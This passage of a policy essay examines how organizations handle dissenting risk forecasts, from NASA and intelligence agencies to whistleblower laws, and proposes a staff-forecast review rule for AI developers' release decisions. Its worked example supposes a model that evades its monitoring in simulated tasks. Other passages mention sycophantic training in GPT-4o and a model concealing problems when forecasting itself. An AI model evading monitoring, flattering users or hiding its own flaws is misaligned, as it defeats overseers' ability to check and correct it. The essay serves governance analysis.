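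NASA also created a formal dissent process. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, along with each side's position and recommendation. A manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Work on the disputed decision usually stops in the meantime, but a manager may go ahead by explicitly accepting responsibility for the risk. In an emergency, the two sides can argue their cases aloud.

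The new arrangements faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank again. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted that NASA might lose the shuttle, but argued that the crew could wait for rescue aboard the International Space Station. The two objectors put their disagreement on record but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

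An organization can reject a dissenting forecast without suppressing it, as NASA did in 2006. Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and he gave reasons for going ahead. Before Challenger, the people who could have stopped the countdown did not know that engineers had objected. The shuttle's safe return in 2006 does not prove Griffin right, just as the safe return of earlier flights with burned O-rings did not prove that they had been safe to fly.

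NASA cannot say how well the process works overall because it has no central record of the disputes. Two appeals are known to have reached the head of the agency, and two cases took between four and seven months. The process has also not guaranteed good decisions. In 2026, NASA accepted a report that found "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns" behind the troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft two years earlier. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, "not hardware," according to Scientific American.

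### Making the decision-maker answer

Some agencies attach dissents to the decision itself, because a dissent can reach the right person and still have no effect. American intelligence agencies print dissents in their joint estimates, so an agency that disagrees can state its own judgment and reasons in the same document that the president or cabinet members receive. This practice kept the doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes on record for later investigators, but it did not oblige the majority to answer them.

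Some agencies make it harder for officials to ignore a dissent. In the US Department of Energy's dissent process, an official who wants to depart from the review panel's recommendation needs a more senior official's approval. At the Food and Drug Administration's center for drugs, the decision-maker has to write a memo explaining the departure. Harrison reports that the center's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. This is a hopeful sign, but the surveys measured how employees felt, not whether the center made better decisions about drugs.

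Samotin and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether intelligence analysts should have a similar duty to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent said yes. One thought it would stop people from cherry-picking as a report moved up the chain of command, and another thought analysts would never invest in the tool unless they had to use it. Opponents expected analysts to treat the duty as a formality, or to resent it so much that they stopped taking the forecasts seriously.

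Both sides were guessing, because no one has tried such a rule, and analysts with no ties to forecasting might be less keen on it. The box-ticking objection is strongest when the crowd and the analyst nearly agree. If the analyst thinks a coup has a 30% chance and the crowd says 35%, there is little to explain, and a stock sentence will do. If the crowd says 75%, a stock sentence would look bad in a later inquiry. Applying the rule only to large gaps would reduce paperwork and make each explanation harder to fake.

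### Appointing someone to disagree

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, a commission of inquiry found that military intelligence had clung to a theory that Egypt was not ready for war. The intelligence directorate then set up a small department to argue against its own conclusions, known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers use the same evidence as everyone else to argue for a different reading, and they can send their papers to senior decision-makers.

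Fifty years later, the directorate still had this unit when it wrongly judged that Hamas did not want a major war, the kind of mistake the unit was created to prevent. One failure, however terrible, doesn't show that the unit was useless, since nobody has published a record of the estimates it changed.

When an engineer who rarely objects opposes a decision, executives have a reason to look harder at it, but they learn nothing from the objection itself when it comes from an official devil's advocate, who objects to every decision. They can learn only from the devil's advocate's arguments, and busy people often judge an argument partly by whether the person making it seems to believe it.

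Experiments by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that dissent helps a group more when it is sincere. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member seemed to hold a minority view sincerely with groups in which they had assigned a member to argue for it, using three versions of the assigned role. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

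These studies used short discussions in small groups and measured people's thinking, not the accuracy of their forecasts. Having a devil's advocate may still be better than having no critic. In 1990, the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decisions made with a devil's advocate were better than those based on a single expert's advice. An organization with a sincere dissenter would do better to let that person speak than to assign a critic. An assigned critic is most needed when everybody agrees, but is also least likely to persuade them then.

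### Protecting and paying people who go outside

If every internal route fails, an employee can go to a regulator, Congress or the press. The best evidence about what happens next comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly, even though American law already banned much of this retaliation.

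Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, and health care companies do a great deal of business with the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries may contribute to this gap. For example, false bills may be easier for staff to spot. But a later study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that had increased these rewards in some parts of the country. Both the number of lawsuits and the share that settled rose there, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract groundless claims.

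Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission has also paid people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money, and awards have totaled more than $2 billion. Awards may need to be this large to make speaking up worthwhile. If it costs an employee $1 million in lost earnings and brings a one-in-ten chance of an award, the award must exceed $10 million for the employee to expect a gain. Even at the top rate of 30%, that requires a penalty of more than $33 million.

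These laws give much less help to someone with an unwelcome forecast. A reward depends on a penalty, which normally requires a broken law. An engineer who thinks a launch has a 13% chance of ending in disaster may not be accusing anyone of breaking the law. Federal employees are also protected when they reasonably believe they are revealing a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but the Project On Government Oversight found that the law often excludes policy disagreements. The office that enforces the law described its application to dissent channels as "untested".

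Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the NRC, learned how uncertain this protection can be. Criscione believed the agency was neglecting the danger that the failure of a large upstream dam posed to a nuclear reactor, and in 2012 sent an unclassified report about it to several congressional offices. Superiors asked the inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general referred Criscione to the Justice Department for possible computer fraud. Prosecutors declined to bring a case and Criscione kept the job, but the episode might still have discouraged colleagues from writing to Congress.

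### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards, from strongest evidence to weakest, by how well each has been shown to achieve its own purpose, which in some cases is narrow.

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it works | Main weakness | Does it depend on a senior patron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity and a neutral recipient (ASRS) | Reports went from none to about 400 a month | Nobody has to act on a report | Little, since a regulation protects the reports |
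| Rewards for outside reporting | More cases where rewards are available or larger | They cover lawbreaking, and seldom forecasts | Little, since the rewards are in statute |
| Independent technical authority and NASA's dissent process | The open disagreement over Discovery in 2006 | Few documented cases | Partly, because the head of NASA can overrule everyone |
| NRC review panels | Published cases that changed policy | Dissenters report damage to their careers | Partly, because managers make the final decision |
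| Dissents printed in estimates | The Iraq dissents survived for investigators to read | Readers can ignore them | Little for printing them, a great deal for getting them read |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Anecdotes, and the Kabul warning that reached the top | Secrecy, fear and no duty to resolve anything | Heavily |
| Devil's advocates | Some laboratory support | Sincere dissenters do better, and Israel's unit did not prevent the 2023 failure | Heavily |
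| A duty to answer crowd forecasts | None, because no one has tried it | It may become a formality | Yes, to introduce it |

Several of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that a forecasting system needs a high-ranking "champion", preferably one who controls money. A champion can get a safeguard started quickly, but Steinberg's channel at USAID suggests that the safeguard can fade soon after the champion leaves. The aviation system also needed a champion, Dow, who won the fight over immunity inside the FAA. But the ban on using pilots' reports against them is now a federal regulation, so pilots don't have to trust whoever holds Dow's old job.

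## Which safeguards would work in AI developers' safety and release decisions?

Employees of AI developers have some legal protection too, but most of it covers people who report a broken rule. An employee who thinks a legal release has a 15% chance of going badly wrong has much less protection.

### What the rules protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An older state law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities or to a superior. Together, the two laws protect an employee who reports that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework.

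SB 53 also protects some forecasts of harm, but only those from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

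*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the law would apparently not protect an employee who reports a danger to 49 people. It also notes that the law excludes contractors, who often test models, and leaves unclear which employees it covers. SB 53 also sets no minimum probability, so an employee can't be sure whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as a substantial danger.

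The largest developers must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Quarterly reporting is too slow for many release decisions. If someone objects two weeks before a launch, the directors might not see the objection until the model has been public for more than two months. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but has a claim under SB 53 against retaliation only with "reasonable cause" for the report, which is a higher standard.

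New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections. Their removal matters less because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to even one person. A contractor who warns about a lawful but dangerous release may therefore have better protection in New York than in California, even though California wrote a law specifically for AI.

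The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees and contractors alike, including those who reasonably suspect that a breach is about to happen. However, a lawful release that looks dangerous is not a breach. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting forecasts. Companies that sign it promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture, according to the code, is that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks.

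The strongest American proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They add that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe.

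In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original whistleblower bill could leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

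Companies' own policies also focus on violations. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy let staff anonymously report possible violations to the responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. OpenAI has a policy for employees who want to raise concerns about violations.

| Rule | Who can report a breach | Who can forecast harm when nobody has broken a rule |
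|---|---|---|
| California's laws | All employees | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and only for catastrophes |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU law | Employees, contractors and some others | Mostly nobody, apart from the voluntary code |
| The federal bill | Employees, and contractors in the defence bill version | The same people, if the danger is substantial and specific |
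| Company policies | Staff, if the company keeps its promise | Unclear |

### Safety cases and outside assessors

Legal protection lets someone voice a forecast, but the company still has to respond to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is more than most organizations in the earlier cases did. But the framework does not require OpenAI to record what its staff thought the risk was. It mentions employees as one source of incident reports but describes no route for challenging the estimate behind a release.

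OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes separate precautions for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company isolates models. Once staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it guards against misuse and misalignment.

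A written safety case is easier to challenge than a general assurance, because a critic can identify the step that fails. But the people who want to go ahead usually write it. If nobody has to answer the critic, the objection could be recorded without changing the conclusion, as happened when the Energy Department's centrifuge experts dissented from the American intelligence estimate on Iraq.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models and safeguards, with rules for resolving disputes and talking to employees. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

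### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. The product head, who owns the official forecast, puts the chance of a serious incident within 60 days at 2%. The company has already defined a serious incident as one that makes it withdraw the model, switch off a feature or notify a victim outside the company. The company asks 21 employees who know the model for their own estimates. They answer anonymously, before seeing the product head's figure or one another's, and their median estimate is 15%.

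Four more weeks of work would cost the company 100 and halve the chance of an incident. An incident would cost 2,000.

| | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that the extra work prevents | 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 | 0.075 × 2,000 = 150 |
| Cost of the extra work | 100 | 100 |
| Better choice | Release now | Delay |

The two choices are equally good if the chance is 10%, so the company only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 10%, not whether 2% or 15% is right.

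Months earlier, the company adopted a rule for such disagreements. If the staff's median forecast is at least 5% and at least three times the owner's figure, the decision goes to three reviewers who do not report to the owner. One could come from another part of the company, one from an outside assessor, and one from the board's safety committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that committee already oversees these decisions. For a question about mass deaths, the minimum would have to be far lower than 5%.

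The reviewers see all the evidence, including the staff's reasons, and have five working days to reply in writing. They must give their own probability, answer each main reason for the staff's figure, and state what would change their minds. The chief executive can still decide to release the model, as the head of NASA decided to launch Discovery, but must sign an explanation. The board must receive the reviewers' reply and the signed explanation before the model is released.

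Suppose the staff are worried mainly because the model got around its monitoring in 3 of 200 simulated tasks, which the owner had blamed on a fault in the test. The reviewers have the fault fixed and the test rerun, and the model still evades monitoring. The reviewers estimate the chance of an incident at 11% for a full release and 4% for a release to 500 vetted customers, and the company chooses the smaller release. The staff's estimate was probably too high, but it led the reviewers to check the owner's explanation.

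The rule must also cover a split or undecided panel. The Challenger launch went ahead because the engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe. The company could instead put the burden of proof on the owner by agreeing in advance to make only the limited release if the reviewers cannot settle on a figure below 10%.

A developer could give this rule some legal force by writing it into its published safety framework. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and an employee who reported that the company had skipped the review would be reporting a breach. An employee who has only a forecast would therefore gain some of the protection that the law gives to people who report lawbreaking. A company could still change its framework just before a release, because the law gives it 30 days to publish the change and a justification.

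SB 53 also gives companies a reason not to ask their staff for forecasts. It excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A public assurance that a model is safe would be harder to defend if the company's files showed that the median staff estimate of the risk was 15%. The company would lose the excuse Hanson describes, that nobody saw the problem coming. This is a good reason to require the question for every release instead of letting the owner of the official judgment decide whether to ask it.

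A company can compare the forecasts with what happened, but one release will settle very little. Suppose that for each of 20 releases, the owners of the official judgment put the chance of a serious incident at 2% and the staff put it at 15%. The chance of two or more serious incidents across the 20 releases is 6% if the owners are right and 82% if the staff are right. Twenty releases would therefore be quite informative, provided the company went ahead with all of them.

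### Forecasts that never get a score

The company wouldn't go ahead with every release, because the rule is meant to stop some. If the company delays a model to fix it, nobody will learn whether the original version would have caused an incident. The forecasts that could be scored would then mostly be for releases the reviewers thought safe, and the staff could look too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on which releases the reviewers had stopped.

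In theory, the company could solve this by releasing a random 5% of the models its reviewers blocked. It would need about 400 blocked releases to get 20 results. If the staff's 15% estimate was right, those 20 releases would cause about three serious incidents, so no developer should do this with a dangerous model.

A better remedy is to ask questions that will have an answer whatever the company decides. Staff can forecast whether outside testers will break a safeguard within two weeks, or whether the model will take an unauthorized action in the next 1,000 simulated tasks. A limited release also provides a result to score, as long as people have made a separate forecast for it. Scoring these forecasts would show who understands the model, but not who is best at predicting rare disasters in public use, and there is no good fix for that limitation.

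Missing scores also make it easier to exaggerate. Suppose an employee believes the chance of a disaster is 15% but says 40% to force a delay. Under the Brier score, this raises the expected penalty by the square of the exaggeration, 0.25², or about 0.06. That is a small penalty to someone who thinks they are preventing a disaster. If the company blocks the release, the employee will avoid even that penalty, because the forecast will never be scored.

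Using the median gives some protection against exaggerated forecasts. With 21 forecasts, the median is the eleventh highest, so the ten people above it could all say 90% without moving it. If those ten actually believed 25%, their exaggeration would raise the average by 31 points. But the median can still move if employees who think the risk is low report a high figure because they want a delay for some other reason. If enough of them did so, the rule would become a vote on the release.

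The owner can distort a forecast too. In the example, the owner could avoid the review by saying 6% instead of 2%, which would bring the staff's median below three times the official figure. That would at least put a higher risk on record. To discourage such adjustments, the company could also send one release in five to the reviewers at random, regardless of the gap. An owner who had raised the figure just enough to avoid review would then sometimes have to justify it.

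### Small groups with a stake in the result

Perhaps only a few dozen people at a company have seen enough of an unreleased model to forecast its behaviour, and many will have read the same test report. If that report is misleading, their forecasts will all be wrong. When the errors of 21 forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasts. The company can get a more reliable average by giving some forecasters different evidence or by briefing people from outside the project. At Google, people outside a project team generally made better forecasts of its deadlines.

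Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small group. On a team of six, a colleague may easily guess who wrote a paragraph about an obscure test. An outside organization could collect the forecasts and rewrite the reasons before passing them on, much as NASA removes pilots' names from their reports. But the reviewers may need to question the one person who understands the problem, who would then have to give up anonymity to persuade them. The company can still forbid retaliation against anyone who is identified.

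Some forecasters can also affect the outcome. An engineer who has predicted an incident might be slow to fix a weakness or quick to report a minor fault as serious. Keeping money out of the forecasting system removes the crudest motive for this. The owner of the official judgment may have more influence, because a product team often decides whether to classify an event as an incident. The company should have someone who is neither a forecaster nor the owner decide whether the forecast came true, using the definition it wrote beforehand.

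Staff who think the risk is 15% will probably work hard to reduce it, so most influence on the outcome will be honest. The forecast should therefore list the safeguards in place on the day it is made. If the team adds a safeguard the next week, forecasters can submit a new figure, and the company can keep both.

### Secrets, leaks and redactions

People who see an internal forecast could profit from it. If they learn that reviewers have stepped in, they know the release date may slip, and could bet on that in a public prediction market or trade the company's shares. Users of public markets already suspect that some well-timed bets on AI release dates come from insiders. A company can forbid such bets and show the forecast only to the reviewers, the chief executive and the board until it has decided. But the owner can more easily bury a forecast that too few people see. One compromise is to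 show the figures to every forecaster as soon as the decision is final, whatever it is.

Staff also need to know which outsiders they may talk to. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and defended the decision by alleging a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers replied that they had worked within the company's norms. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Whoever was right about the dismissals, a dissent rule should name the outside reviewers and state that showing them the evidence is part of a forecaster's job.

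The public will still see much less than the reviewers do. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. During that time, an investigator could compare the public version with the original, which would have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's research speed.

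Reviewers could also publish two probabilities, one based only on the public evidence and one based on all the evidence. If the figures were 5% and 11%, readers would learn that the hidden evidence was worrying without learning what it was. On the day of the decision, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that reveals nothing about the record's contents but would no longer match if anybody changed them. Neither measure would let outsiders check the reviewers' reasoning, so they would still have to trust somebody who had seen the secret evidence.

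### Would an AI forecaster help?

An AI model can't lose a promotion over a forecast. It can also make hundreds of forecasts about small questions before each release, so it would build a track record quickly. The 2025 report on the AIA Forecaster found that this automated system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. It was less accurate than the prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but its forecasts and those prices combined were more accurate than the prices alone. Models have improved greatly since then, so a system built today should do better.

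These results are less informative about unreleased models. Public tests mostly use questions on subjects such as politics and economics, where an AI system can read plenty of news. To forecast a safety incident, the system would need the developer's confidential test results, and if those were misleading, its forecast would be too.

A model can also be biased, even though it has no career to protect. Its developer trained it, and training can teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The person asking can also choose which answer to report. If a model's estimates average 15%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an owner who asks ten times and reports only the lowest answer will report about 7% on average, which is below the 10% at which the company should delay.

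Someone other than the owner of the official judgment should choose the forecasting model, the wording of the question and the number of attempts in advance, and keep every answer. The model awaiting release should not forecast its own behaviour, in case its forecast conceals a problem. An older model or another company's model would be safer, though giving a rival's model the evidence could expose secrets.

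With these precautions, an AI forecast would usefully supplement the staff's forecasts. It could show reviewers a risk that nobody had dared to mention, and an employee may find it easier to agree with an AI's estimate of 15% than to be the first to suggest that number. It should not replace the staff's forecasts, because some of what employees know is never written down where a model could read it. For example, the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no measurement that they could have given to a model.

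### When rivals make delay expensive

A company can accept the staff's forecast and still release the model. If a competitor is about to launch, four weeks of delay might cost 300 instead of 100. Delaying would then be worthwhile for the company only if the chance of an incident was above 30%, so the staff's forecast of 15% would no longer justify it. The same happens if other people bear most of the harm. If the delay costs 100 but the company would pay only a fifth of the 2,000, delaying would be worthwhile for it only if the chance was above 50%.

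Reviewers can include the full harm to society in their calculation, but the company's leaders may not follow their advice even when the forecast is right. No forecasting rule can fix that. Rules that bind every developer would help more, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too.

So far, American developers have mainly made promises. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and that leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. These measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. According to MultiState, California and New York also left mandatory outside audits out of their laws. Neither state therefore requires an independent check on whether a developer listened to its staff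 before a release.
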